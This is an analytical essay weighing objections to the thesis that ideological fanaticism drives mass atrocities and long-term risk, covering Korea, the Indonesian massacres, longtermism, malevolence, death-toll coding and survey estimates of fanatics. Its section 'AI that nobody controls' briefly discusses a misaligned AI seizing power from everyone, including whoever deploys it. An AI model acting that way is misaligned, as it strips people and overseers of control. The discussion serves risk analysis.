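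The institutional case depends most on the claim that unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it. If engineers could build an AI with good values and prove that those values would never drift, it might be safe to give that AI concentrated power, and the urgent task would be to choose the right values. Without such a proof, keeping fanatics out of power helps only until a later ruler's values change. The fanaticism thesis is compatible with part of this argument, because a fanatic in power is dangerous immediately, while a decent ruler might leave time to build better checks.

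Another commenter objected that great imbalances of power had also done some good. For example, Western empires spread analytic philosophy by force, and it might otherwise have had far fewer practitioners. The commenter thought the empires' actions were terrible overall, but did not want to abolish such imbalances before finding a better way to spread good ideas. The first commenter answered that extreme imbalance leads to stagnation, much as a monopoly does, and that moderate imbalance is probably best.

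A third commenter described a danger that doesn't require fanatics. Althaus and co-authors had called American leadership in AI a fragile advantage for democracy. The commenter thought this a massive understatement, because if an American company built superintelligent AI, its chief executive or board would by default decide what the AI did, and the country would in effect become an oligarchy or a dictatorship. The government might recognize the danger in time to prevent this. But the executives would not have to be certain of a doctrine or hate anyone, which is why people who worry about coups do not want to limit their attention to zealots.

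The two camps also estimate different things. Clare put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, partly because a totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most countries would have strong reasons to work against it. Althaus was less sure that they would, because autocracies often help one another. Germany, Italy and Japan did so in the 1940s, and Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem loosely allied today. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was unlikely to rule even most of humanity's future. But he thought there might be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a smaller share of it and cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

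The second figure is 300 times the first, but the two are compatible because they describe different events. Althaus offered his number tentatively and said he had not thought about it much. The outcome he considered, a tyranny over 1% of the universe, matters most to people whose main concern is suffering. Someone trying to prevent s-risks might consider it one of the worst things that could happen, while someone who mainly hopes for a flourishing future could regard it as a tragic but limited loss.

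### North and South Korea

Both sides cite Korea as support for their view. The two halves of the country shared a language, a culture and centuries of history until 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the north and American troops the south. South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer than North Koreans. Nearly half of the North's 26 million people are malnourished, and the state keeps political prisoners in camps where guards torture them.

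On the institutional reading, North and South Korea diverged because similar people lived under different rules. Southerners can own businesses, travel, read what they like and vote out a government, while Northerners can do none of this and their rulers have no reason to fear them. Belief appears to explain little of the difference, since Koreans on both sides of the border began with much the same beliefs.

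Althaus and co-authors call the comparison between North and South Korea almost a natural experiment on the power of fanaticism, among other factors. In a footnote to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they accept that institutions are the immediate cause of the difference. But they argue that institutions usually come from the values of their founders, and that Kim Il Sung and his ideology, Juche (a Korean form of communism that stresses self-reliance), played a crucial part in creating North Korea's. They compare this to the Holocaust, which required a system of camps but would not have happened without Nazi ideology.

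The natural experiment of Korea's division can show that something about the two halves led to their different outcomes, but not which difference mattered. The North had a communist ideology, a planned economy, a totalitarian government and Soviet backing, and the South had none of them. The comparison does show that a lack of democracy was not enough to produce the North's outcome, since South Korea had authoritarian rulers for most of the time until 1987, including many of its years of fastest growth. This gives some support to the fanaticism thesis, though an institutionalist would answer that the South's rulers allowed private property and trade.

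The dates make it hard to see Juche as a cause of Kim Il Sung's dictatorship. His government proclaimed the North Korean state in 1948, and he first set out Juche in a 1955 speech, when he already ran a one-party dictatorship on the Soviet model. His earlier communism is a more plausible cause. But Kim would probably never have ruled without the Soviet army, which was in Korea more by an accident of how the Second World War ended than because of anything Koreans believed.

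The two readings may also explain different stages of the regime. Kim's beliefs help explain how it began. His grandson now runs it, and outsiders can only guess how sincerely he or his officials believe the official doctrine, but the camps hold prisoners whether or not the guards believe it. If this pattern is general, ideology matters most for preventing such a state from arising, and institutions for estimating how long it could last.

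### Liberal states and the Indonesian massacres

Some critics think that a search for zealots overlooks dangerous people who appear perfectly reasonable. An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology made this argument in a long comment on the 2026 report, drawing on a tradition in which ideology is strongest when people mistake it for common sense. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, for instance, argued that rulers often keep control through consent more than force, because most people come to accept the rulers' view of the world as natural. As a set of premises, the objection is:

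1. People can support mass killing in the name of ideas that they regard as rational and universal.
2. Liberal states have done this, for example by backing the massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66.
3. Such ideas are hard to recognise as ideology, because the people who hold them consider them neutral.
4. Something in the ideas themselves, and not just a failure to live up to them, contributes to the harm.

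The Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States and other Western powers. General Suharto came to power and ruled until 1998. The commenter wrote that Western discussions of liberalism rarely mention these events, although the United States was promoting liberal democracy at the time as a way for all peoples to free themselves.

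Althaus called the massacres among the worst atrocities of the twentieth century and agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility. He added other cases, including the 1953 coup in Iran and the Vietnam War. But he blamed fanatical anti-communism. He thought that the officials involved had betrayed liberal principles and that those principles explain why the killings were wrong.

Other readers replied that communists say the same thing about Stalin. They argued that if every crime by a liberal state counts as a departure from liberalism, no crime could ever count against liberalism. Althaus answered that the two systems work differently. American intelligence officers had to hide their operations from Congress and the public because the operations conflicted with the country's declared principles. The government later declassified documents about the operations, so anyone can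 now read about them and condemn them. Marxist-Leninists, by contrast, meant to give all power to one party and suppress their class enemies, so terror was a foreseeable result of their plan. Althaus agreed with another commenter who warned liberals against thinking themselves safe from error.

His distinction is reasonable, but correction came very late for Indonesians, who lived under Suharto for three decades, and opening the archives did not help the dead. Admitting mistakes after 30 years is much better than never admitting them, as long as the mistakes are reversible. If the concern is lock-in, even a decade without correction could be too long.

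Blaming fanatical anti-communism also creates a problem for the fanaticism thesis, because Althaus and co-authors argue that fanaticism and democracy are incompatible. If fanatics helped direct United States foreign policy in the 1960s, then a democracy can tolerate fanatics for years and let them do great harm abroad, even while it protects most of its own citizens. That conclusion would broaden the report's warning and bring it closer to the Indonesian commenter's point.

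Much of the remaining exchange concerned the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists. Two of them, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, argued after the rise of Nazism that reason itself could become a tool of domination. Althaus objected that the Nazis had rejected the Enlightenment outright. They burned books, put the leader's intuition above evidence and replaced biology with racial myths. In Althaus's view, running trains efficiently did not make them rational in the sense Enlightenment thinkers cared about.

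The commenter replied that Horkheimer and Adorno had made a subtler claim, that modern people learn to calculate and control with great skill but can use this skill without judging what it is for. A civil servant, for example, might plan a deportation with the same methods he would use to plan a harvest. Althaus accepted that technical skill and moral judgement can separate, but he denied that Enlightenment values cause this. He wrote that barbarism is far older than modernity and that liberal democracies have better records than the societies that came before them.

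By the end they agreed on much, including that institutions and incentives distort people's reasoning. They still disagreed about whether something in liberal or technocratic thinking itself contributes to the harm, and the objection depends on that claim. The fanatical triad describes officials in Washington well enough if they backed the killings because they had abandoned their principles. But if they were confident that their principles were right for everyone and backed the killings for that reason, then people who think of themselves as moderate are part of the danger, and a test for dogma and hatred might miss them. A historian could make some progress by studying how the officials justified the policy to one another in private.

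### The charge that longtermism is itself fanatical

The philosopher Émile Torres, who earlier published as Phil Torres, has made a related criticism of the people who warned of this danger, arguing that longtermism could justify atrocities. Avital Balwit, a researcher at the institute that Nick Bostrom ran in Oxford, wrote a defence. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reproduced her text with objections interspersed, claiming that she had misunderstood nearly everything and had a conflict of interest in defending her boss's views.

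An example with invented figures shows why the worry arises. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁵ people, and some action would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The action would save 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000,000 lives on average. Someone who counted only expected lives might conclude that it was right to kill 100,000 people today to make the action possible. Revolutionaries who expected paradise have reasoned similarly, since an enormous future good seems to justify any harm now.

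One answer is that the calculation permits atrocities only for someone who accepts no limits on what they may do for a good cause. A longtermist can believe both that the future matters enormously and that murder is wrong. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord warned readers never to think that the importance of the cause entitles them to do whatever it takes. Longtermists can also argue that they should avoid drastic and irreversible acts because their estimates are extremely uncertain. Proposals for a long reflection are based on the idea that nobody yet knows what the best future would be, while a dogmatist would see no need for such reflection.

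Most longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A footnote to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that this movement too might become fanatical. Althaus and co-authors give this as one reason they prefer to promote classical liberalism, which has concrete safeguards such as the separation of powers. They also deny that the world must strip fanatics of all power at any cost, because such absolutism would itself risk war.

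Longtermists do not meet the triad's conditions just by caring about huge numbers. A typical longtermist is uncertain about many things and has no hated enemy. But Torres's charge is about where the doctrine could lead, so the good character of its present supporters does not fully answer it. Their restraint comes from other moral beliefs, which a later supporter might not share. Someone who was certain about the arithmetic and came to see rivals as enemies of humanity's survival would be much closer to all three traits.

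### Cruel individuals without a cause

Some of the people who take bad human values seriously might still think that personality matters more than doctrine. Althaus himself had worked on malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, before he wrote about fanaticism. The case for putting it first would be:

1. The leaders of the worst regimes nearly all had strongly malevolent traits.
2. Such people choose or invent ideologies that suit them, so the ideology is often a result of the personality.
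3. A leader needs an ideology mainly to win followers, and AI could do the work of followers.
4. A malevolent person with advanced AI would therefore be as dangerous without a cause as with one.

Malevolence and fanaticism are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but had little or no ideology. Some religious fighters are not especially cruel by temperament and kill out of a sincere sense of duty. Many fanatics will also die for their cause, which malevolent people are usually too self-centred to do.

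Malevolence and fanaticism overlap heavily, however, and Althaus and co-authors describe how each can strengthen the other. People with malevolent traits find hatred and violence easier, and they may be drawn to a creed that excuses both. A narcissist may decide that he has a world-historical mission, start a movement, and rise in it because he is ruthless and manipulative. His followers are too devoted to notice his character. Stalin, Mao and Hitler were probably both malevolent and fanatical, so it is hard to tell from their careers which trait mattered more.

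Fanaticism and malevolence may differ most in what they would lead someone to do with unlimited power. A sadist's wishes tend to centre on himself, and he might be satisfied with a limited number of victims or accept a bribe to leave people alone. A fanatic is more likely to hold a general principle, such as that all unbelievers deserve to suffer, which sets no natural limit on the harm. Althaus and co-authors also think fanatics are more likely than malevolent people to approve of their own harmful wishes.

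The malevolence view depends most on the premise that ideology is mainly a way to win followers. In the past, a cruel man without a cause could seldom raise an army, which is one reason Bundy killed dozens of people and Hitler killed millions. If AI removed the need for human followers, people like Bundy would gain more from it than people like Hitler, who could already recruit. This is awkward for proponents of the fanaticism thesis, who hold that AI could let people cause mass harm without controlling a state. But the premise is false if an ideology also changes what its holders want, as it seems to in sincere believers with no taste for cruelty.

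### AI that nobody controls

Many researchers in AI safety worry less about who commands a powerful AI than about whether anybody will. They use "misaligned" for an AI that pursues goals its principal did not intend. Their reason for ranking fanaticism lower has three premises:

1. Developers may build AI that is far more capable than people before they can reliably control its goals.
2. Such an AI could take power from everyone, including any fanatic who believed that it served him.
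3. This is much more likely than a fanatic's gaining control of an AI that obeys him.

Althaus and co-authors accept that misaligned AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without power, but they disagree about the worst outcomes. An AI with a strange goal would have no particular reason to make people suffer and might just get rid of them, but an AI that faithfully served someone who wanted his enemies to suffer forever could produce a future much worse than extinction.

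How much attention fanaticism deserves then depends on how bad the worst futures are, as well as how likely they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, which we give a badness of 1, and that a fanatic with an obedient AI has a 0.1% chance of bringing about a future of endless torment. If that future is 10 times as bad as extinction, its expected badness is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for misaligned AI. If it is 200 times as bad, its expected badness is 0.2, twice that of misaligned AI. People who think nothing could be much worse than extinction will therefore still prioritize misaligned AI, while people who give great weight to extreme suffering may not.

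The argument for putting misaligned AI first depends on its claim about likelihood, which could change as research advances. An AI that obeys nobody would not obey a fanatic either. As intent alignment improves, humanity becomes less likely to lose control of AI, but it matters more who gives the AI orders. Althaus and co-authors still consider alignment research beneficial overall. They also mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned AI has fanatical values that it might have learned from the people who made it.

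### What each view depends on

| View | Premise on which it stands or falls | Disputed questions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism is a distinct danger | The future will depend on what the powerful want for its own sake | Could AI make anyone's rule permanent? Would fanatics keep their values after reflection? |
| Institutions and power come first | Unchecked power is dangerous whoever holds it | How much mass killing happened without fanatics? Could AI make anyone's rule permanent? |
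| The diagnosis is too narrow | Liberal or technocratic ideas themselves contribute to atrocities | How much of history's mass killing does fanaticism explain, and who counts as a fanatic? |
| Malevolent individuals matter more | Ideology is mainly a way to win followers | Would sincere believers without cruel traits also want extreme harm, and would they still want it after reflection? |
| Misaligned AI matters more | Losing control of AI is much more likely than a fanatic's gaining control of it | Could fanatics get hold of advanced AI? How much worse than extinction could the result be? |

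## How much of history's mass killing fanaticism explains

Althaus and co-authors call ideological fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. This could mean that fanatics did most of the killing, that most of the victims would have lived if their killers had not been fanatics, or that fanatics who gain power are likely to kill on an enormous scale. A list of atrocities can support the first claim, since it can show who did the killing. Testing the second also requires knowing what other rulers would have done in the same circumstances, and testing the third requires knowing how many fanatical rulers never committed a great massacre.

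### The death toll since 1800

The claim rests on a list in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* of 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed about 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%, while the other 106 killed about 800,000 people each on average. Anyone who understands the worst few cases therefore understands most of the deaths, but the result also depends heavily on how historians interpret a handful of events. The ten worst include these:

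| Episode | Fanatical? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion (China, 1850–64) | Yes | The toll includes deaths from hunger and disease |
| Dungan Revolt (China, 1862–77) | Yes | The toll is especially uncertain and includes hunger and disease |
| King Leopold II's Congo | No, mainly greed | Colonial racism also played a part |
| First World War | No, mainly rivalry between states | Fervent nationalism also played a part |
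| Stalin's Soviet Union | Yes | The toll includes the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 |
| Second World War (three entries) | Yes | It could be a single entry |
| Mao's China | Yes | The toll leaves out the famine of the Great Leap Forward |

The Taiping Rebellion shows that a movement can fit the fanatical triad without any modern political doctrine. It began when Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers fought to rid China of "demons", mainly its Manchu rulers, and the war killed more than 20 million people.

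Althaus and co-authors also sorted the deaths by motive and by type of regime, using only episodes with more than 500,000 deaths. These episodes killed 253 million people in total. They attribute 174 million of these deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. The remaining 39 million (15%) belong to neither group, which is unsurprising because even the Congo and the First World War had mixed motives. These unassigned deaths don't change the main finding, since the fanatical share would be 69% if none of them counted as fanatical and 84% if all of them did.

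Totalitarian regimes account for 153 million deaths (60%), authoritarian ones for 76 million (30%) and democracies for less than 3%. Fanatics in totalitarian regimes killed 138 million people. Subtracting these figures from one another gives the following breakdown:

| Deaths in millions | Fanatical | Not classed as fanatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| All others | 36 | 64 | 100 |
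| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

Fanatics account for 90% of the deaths under totalitarian regimes but only 36% of the deaths elsewhere. One could argue that institutions matter most, because fanatics do most of their killing when they have a totalitarian state, or that fanaticism matters more, because totalitarian states without fanatics killed fairly few people. Neither argument is secure, because ideological control is part of the definition of totalitarianism. Totalitarian states without fanaticism are therefore unusual, which makes the two factors hard to separate.

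### How much the coding matters

Splitting the Second World War into three entries affects the count of eight fanatical entries out of ten, but not the number of deaths. Merging the three would leave eight entries, six of them fanatical. Two other episodes would take the two free places, so the count could be anything from six to eight. Althaus and co-authors point out that adjusting for world population would also change the list. The Taiping Rebellion would be equivalent to about 150 million deaths today, and the list would probably include the Napoleonic Wars, which were mostly a contest between great powers. Their inclusion would reduce the fanatical entries to seven.

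Positions near the bottom of any such list are uncertain. Matthew White, who ranks history's worst atrocities on his website Book of Horrible Things, puts the Congo Free State at 10 million deaths and the Russian Civil War at 9 million. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the order could easily be wrong. That matters here because the Congo Free State was a business run for profit, while the Russian Civil War was fought between communists and their enemies.

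White's ranking also shows that struggles for a throne would probably account for a larger share of the deaths if the count began 2,000 years ago. He gives 13 million deaths for the An Lushan revolt, in which a Chinese frontier army turned on the government in 755, and 10 million for the collapse of China under a usurper around the year 20. Neither was obviously a war of belief. The Thirty Years War between Catholics and Protestants, at 7.5 million, was at least partly a war of belief.

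Estimates of the totals vary just as widely. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) puts deaths from mass killing since the start of the twentieth century at between 80 million and 200 million. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) cautions that the record is incomplete for the distant past and for places outside Europe, and that its source studies differ greatly in how they count deaths. The counting method matters for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, where Althaus and co-authors estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths.

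The table below shows how much the fanatical share changes under different choices. It starts from the published totals and changes one thing at a time, except where noted. It uses rough death tolls of 4 million for the Holodomor, 30 million for the Great Leap famine, 27.5 million for the famines in British India, 30 million for the Atlantic and Arab slave trades together, and 20 million for Japan's war in China.

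| Choice (arithmetic) | Fanatical deaths (millions) | All deaths (millions) | Fanatical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 174 | 253 | 69% |
| Leave out the Holodomor | 170 | 249 | 68% |
| Add the Great Leap famine as fanatical | 204 | 283 | 72% |
| Add the British Indian famines as non-fanatical | 174 | 280.5 | 62% |
| Add both sets of famines | 204 | 310.5 | 66% |
| Add both slave trades as non-fanatical | 174 | 283 | 61% |
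| Treat Japan's war in China as non-fanatical | 154 | 253 | 61% |
| Add the Indian famines and slave trades, and treat Japan's war as non-fanatical | 154 | 310.5 | 50% |

Fanaticism's share of the deaths falls to half only if three choices are all made against the thesis. One of them, including the slave trades, is unreasonable because most of those deaths came before 1800. Whether to count Japan's war as fanatical is more debatable. Japanese soldiers learned to revere a divine emperor and despise surrender, and some pilots flew their planes into enemy ships. But Japan's leaders also wanted land, oil and security, much as other empires had. Counting this one war as non-fanatical changes the share about as much as including the slave trades.

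Althaus and co-authors offer a more cautious version of their claim, using only cases they consider unambiguous: the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion. They say these almost certainly killed more than 100 million people, which they call a clear majority of the deaths. One hundred million would be 55% of the deaths in the ten worst episodes but only 38% of the 266 million on the whole list. The true number is probably well above 100 million, so the claim of a majority may still be right, but it requires either higher estimates for these cases or the inclusion of some more debatable ones.

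Classifying each war as a single event also overstates how much of the killing fanatics did themselves. Qing armies killed vast numbers of people while suppressing the Taiping and Dungan rebels, and their aim was to keep an empire together. One could argue that the rebels' fanaticism set off the war and is therefore partly responsible for all the deaths, but by the same reasoning Qing misrule is also partly responsible, because it set off the rebellion.

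### Why most famines are missing

The count includes only intentional deaths because Althaus and co-authors want to learn what people value for its own sake. They compare this to the law, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because a murderer's intention makes him more dangerous in future. Most deaths since 1800 were from illness, old age and hunger, so a count of all deaths would be a poor guide to human values. The choice also fits their view that technology will eventually prevent most unwanted harm.

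Counting only intentional deaths requires deciding which famines were intentional. It does not make the result circular, since two of the ten worst atrocities were not mainly motivated by fanaticism.

The count includes the Holodomor on the grounds that Stalin deliberately worsened the famine to crush Ukrainian nationalism, although historians still argue about his intentions. It leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward as an unintended result of delusional ideas about farming. But some of those deaths were intentional. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that local officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death in those years.

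Dogmatic certainty, the first trait of the triad, explains well how the rest of the Great Leap's victims died. Officials who admitted that the harvest had failed risked punishment as enemies of the Party, so they reported imaginary surpluses, and the government took grain that the villages needed to survive. Peasants could starve this way without anyone wanting them dead. By leaving out this famine, Althaus and co-authors ignore one of the main ways dogmatic certainty causes deaths, and they understate the harm fanaticism has done.

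Althaus and co-authors blame the famines in British India on drought, colonialism and faith in free markets, and they leave out the 25 to 30 million deaths because the British did not engineer starvation. But during the famine of 1876–78, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the grain trade, and merchants kept exporting grain while millions starved. A ruler who could save people with a modest sacrifice and chooses not to shows how little he values them, even if he does not want them to die. If technology will one day let the powerful prevent almost any harm, we will be able to infer more about their values from what they allow than we can now.

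The choice also affects the comparison between political systems. Democracies account for less than 3% of the deaths in the published count. Adding the Indian famines would raise that share to about 12% if Victorian Britain counts as a democracy. That classification is generous, since few Britons and no Indians could vote for its government.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum extended the objection to wild animals, whose suffering the commenter thought was at least a thousand times worse than any ideological atrocity. The commenter asked why a wish to kill enemies should shape the long-term future more than a wish to leave nature alone. Althaus answered, as he had about other incidental suffering, that people who do not want the suffering are easier to bargain with than fanatics who do.

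That answer assumes that somebody will make an offer and that the powerful will listen. Critics at the time told Lytton that relief would save lives, and he thought they were sentimental. People who stay indifferent through a famine might also stay indifferent despite a good deal of moral persuasion.

### What might have happened without fanatics

Even if fanatics killed 69% of the victims, someone else might have killed some of those people otherwise. The commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* who blamed most atrocities on imbalances of power pointed out that China's rebels had real grievances against the government and that Germany was unhappy about its treatment after the First World War, so conflict might have broken out anyway. Althaus agreed that ideology is never the only cause, but he thought the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly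 not have happened without fanaticism.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many cancers smoking causes, because some smokers would have developed cancer anyway. Their usual formula can be adapted to killing:

share of deaths due to fanaticism = share of deaths caused by fanatics × (1 − 1 ÷ R)

R is the number of people fanatics killed divided by the number that non-fanatics would have killed in the same circumstances. If R is 2, fanaticism would explain half of the 69% of deaths that fanatics caused, or about 35% of all the deaths. If R is 10, it would explain 62%. If R is 1, it would explain none, even though fanatics caused 69% of the deaths.

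Nobody knows the value of R, and it surely differs from case to case. A nationalist German government without Nazi racial doctrine might well have gone to war to recover territory, but it is very hard to imagine it trying to kill every Jew in Europe, including people who lived far from any front and had no army. R would therefore be close to 1 for some of the fighting and very large for the Holocaust.

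People can also kill one another at very high rates without anything like a modern ideology. Althaus and co-authors cite estimates by Thomson and Halstead of 103 to 124 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people among hunter-gatherers, and 277 to 595 in early farming societies. The figure for the twentieth century, including both world wars, is 75. If these estimates are even roughly right, fanaticism is not needed to explain why people fight. It may do more to explain why some keep killing after they have won, or try to destroy a whole category of people who pose no military threat.

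### The fanatics who did not kill

A list of atrocities leaves out the fanatics who never committed one, so a historian estimating the danger from fanatical regimes would also need to know how much of the time fanatics were in power.

One way to measure this is in regime-years, where a government that rules for ten years contributes ten. The shares in the following example are invented, because no agreed count of fanatical regimes exists. If eight of the ten worst atrocities were fanatical, the relative danger is:

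(8 ÷ fanatics' share of regime-years) ÷ (2 ÷ everybody else's share)

If fanatics held power for 10% of regime-years and committed eight of these ten atrocities, a fanatical regime would be 36 times as likely as any other to commit one in a given year, because (8 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.9) = 36. It would be only 6 times as likely if fanatics held power for 40% of regime-years, and no more likely than any other regime if they held it for 80%.

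Even if the ratio were high, most fanatical regimes might not commit a great atrocity. Suppose fanatics ruled for 1,000 of 10,000 regime-years and committed eight of the top ten atrocities. That is a chance of 0.8% a year, or about 15% for a regime that lasts 20 years, which would still be a very good reason to keep fanatics out of government.

The denominator, the share of time that fanatics held power, depends on how strictly one applies the label. Althaus and co-authors suggest that ancient rulers such as the pharaohs and the Roman emperors generally had all three traits of the triad. If believing in one's own divinity and being ready to slaughter enemies are enough, then many nineteenth-century monarchs might come close, and the share would be large. If the label covers only regimes like Hitler's, the share is small, but then counting the Dungan rebels as fanatics needs an explanation.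 Fanaticism would look most dangerous if a historian applied a loose standard to those who committed the atrocities and a strict one to everyone else.

The timing of the worst regimes complicates the comparison further. Stalin, Hitler and Mao ruled large populations when states had railways, modern weapons and files on their citizens. A fanatical sultan in 1810 could not have killed as many people. The three cases are also not independent. The Soviet Union helped Mao to power, and Hitler presented his movement as Germany's defence against Bolshevism. Eight entries in a list of ten may therefore reflect only three or four separate occasions on which fanatics gained control of a powerful state.

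### Ideology among the causes of mass killing

Some political scientists avoid part of this problem by studying mass killing with comparison groups. In a 2003 article, Barbara Harff examined 126 political upheavals between 1955 and 1997, such as civil wars and regime collapses. In 35 of them, the authorities or their rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their political allegiance). This let her ask what distinguished these 35 from the other 91.

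In her model, the odds of genocide or politicide were about two and a half times as high if the ruling elite had an "exclusionary ideology", other things being equal. She used this term for belief systems with an overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. Autocratic government multiplied the odds by about three and a half, and an earlier genocide in the same country by more than three. If an upheaval would otherwise have had a 20% chance of leading to mass killing, an exclusionary ideology would raise that chance to about 38%.

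This is some of the best evidence that ideology matters in its own right, because Harff controlled for the type of government. It also suggests a much smaller effect than the 36-fold difference in the example above, though the two are hard to compare directly. Harff studied countries already in turmoil, so her estimate leaves out the ideologues' part in causing it, and her period starts after Hitler and Stalin were dead. Her category is also wider than the triad. It includes rigid anti-communism, so it would cover the Indonesian killings of 1965–66 without stretching the definition.

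In a 2018 article, Nam Kyu Kim compared leaders who came to power through revolutions with other leaders around the world between 1955 and 2004. He found that the revolutionaries were more likely to start a genocide or politicide. The chaos that follows a revolution does not fully explain this, because the revolutionaries also did so later in their rule. Kim found evidence that exclusionary ideologies contributed, but he also argued that revolutionaries tend to take risks, think violence works, and have a disciplined organisation left over from the struggle. A leader with these characteristics but a milder ideology might still be dangerous.

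The economist Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, covers 1800 to 2020, almost the same period as Althaus and co-authors. In his model, groups commit atrocities to acquire territory, and a shared identity makes them care more about their own side and less about the other. He found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion was more powerful than ethnicity. These findings fit the second trait of the triad quite well. They give less support to the idea that atrocities need dogmatic certainty, because an ordinary desire for land, combined with a strong sense of "us" and "them", could produce the same pattern.

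Harff, Kim and Eswaran all give ideology or identity some weight, but their statistics don't show how it affects a government that decides to kill. Benjamin Valentino argued in his 2004 book *Final Solutions* that mass killing is usually a strategy that a small group of leaders chooses, often after trying something milder, because they think it is the best way to reach an important goal or remove a serious threat. He compared eight cases, including the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and the civil war in Guatemala, and concluded that widespread public hatred was neither necessary for mass killing nor a good predictor of it.

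Valentino and two colleagues also studied wars between 1945 and 2000, and found that mass killing was much more likely when a government faced guerrillas, especially guerrillas with strong civilian support. An army that cannot find the fighters may kill or remove the villagers who feed them. A government must be ruthless to do this, but it doesn't have to be utopian, and the massacres can look much the same whoever commits them.

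Leaders who kill for strategic reasons may still be pursuing a fanatical goal. A government that wants to collectivise every farm within a few years will meet resistance that a more patient government would avoid. Valentino pointed out that most communist regimes did not commit mass killing, and that the worst ones tried to transform society fastest. On his account, leaders' aims are much more worrying than the number of fanatics in the population. Surveys that find extreme opinions would then be less alarming, though a leader with extreme aims still needs some way of reaching power.

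Leader Maynard gives ideology a larger role, but he argues that perpetrators and their supporters mostly justify mass killing as a matter of security rather than as a way to create a utopia. They exaggerate a threat, treat a whole group as guilty of some crime, and persuade themselves that they have no alternative. Some sincerely believe this, while others go along because their institutions and colleagues expect it. His case studies include Stalin's repression, the Rwandan genocide, and the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, which elected governments carried out.

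If he is right, the triad is an extreme form of something common. Many governments exaggerate threats and some hold civilians responsible for their rulers' acts, so the danger comes in degrees and can grow quickly in a war. This helps explain how people with no history of zealotry come to approve of massacres. It also weakens the case for watching for fanatics in particular, since an official who spoke only of national defence would not sound like a fanatic.

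### Three explanations of the Great Purge

Even the commenter who blamed most atrocities on imbalances of power thought that only ideology could explain Stalin's Great Purge. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people. An order of July 1937 set execution quotas for each region, initially totaling almost 76,000, and regional officials wrote to Moscow to ask for higher ones. The victims of the purge included three of the country's five marshals, a few years before Germany invaded.

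Strategy may partly explain Stalin's terror, which removed everyone who might have replaced him and discouraged anyone else from trying. But he could have achieved this by killing a few thousand officials. The quotas fell mainly on former prosperous peasants, priests, petty criminals and members of national minorities, most of whom had no means of threatening him.

Security concerns better explain who died. Stalin expected a war and feared that people with a grudge or with relatives abroad would help the invader. His lieutenant Vyacheslav Molotov still defended the terror decades later, arguing that it had removed a potential fifth column. In a toast in November 1937, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the socialist state "by his deeds or his thoughts", along with the person's family.

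The fear makes sense only to someone who already believed that class and nationality determine loyalty. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, has remarked that the Soviet archives surprised those who expected cynicism, because the leaders talked about class enemies in private much as they did in public. A ruler who feared a German attack but did not share their doctrine might have hunted for spies, but he would have had reason to keep his best generals. Stalin's police also arrested stamp collectors and Esperanto speakers because they wrote letters to foreigners.

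## How widespread fanaticism is and whether it could reach control of AI

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts the number of fanatics at 500 million to one billion people, or 6–12% of humanity. This number is only a rough guide to what a leader like Stalin could do, but it affects how easily such a leader could find followers, voters and successors.

### How the estimate adds up

Althaus and co-authors reached this figure by estimating the size of four groups, mostly from surveys that are 10 to 20 years old.

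| Group | Millions | Main evidence | Date of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 | American views on Christian "dominion", African views on violence against civilians | 2023 and 2008–09 |
| Radical Muslims | About 400 | Support for executing people who leave Islam, support for suicide bombing | 2008–12 |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 | Almost no usable surveys | – |
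| Radical communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 | A guess about how many Chinese Communist Party members are sincere | – |

The four groups add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, so the published range allows for 100 to 155 million who belong to more than one group. Ethno-nationalists account for nearly four fifths of the gap between the low and high totals. Perhaps billions of people think their own ethnic group is superior, but pollsters have rarely asked whether they would support driving out or subjugating other groups.

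The communist figure is also mostly guesswork. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members, and Althaus and co-authors suppose that 5–25% of them are true believers. They point out that 40% of members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. But a member could believe in feng shui and still want to crush the Party's enemies.

Part of the figure for Christians has better support. The figure includes about 50 million Americans and about 100 million Africans. The other 50 to 100 million live elsewhere, and no survey supports that number, although Althaus and co-authors think Christians in Europe and Latin America are probably less fanatical than American and African Christians.

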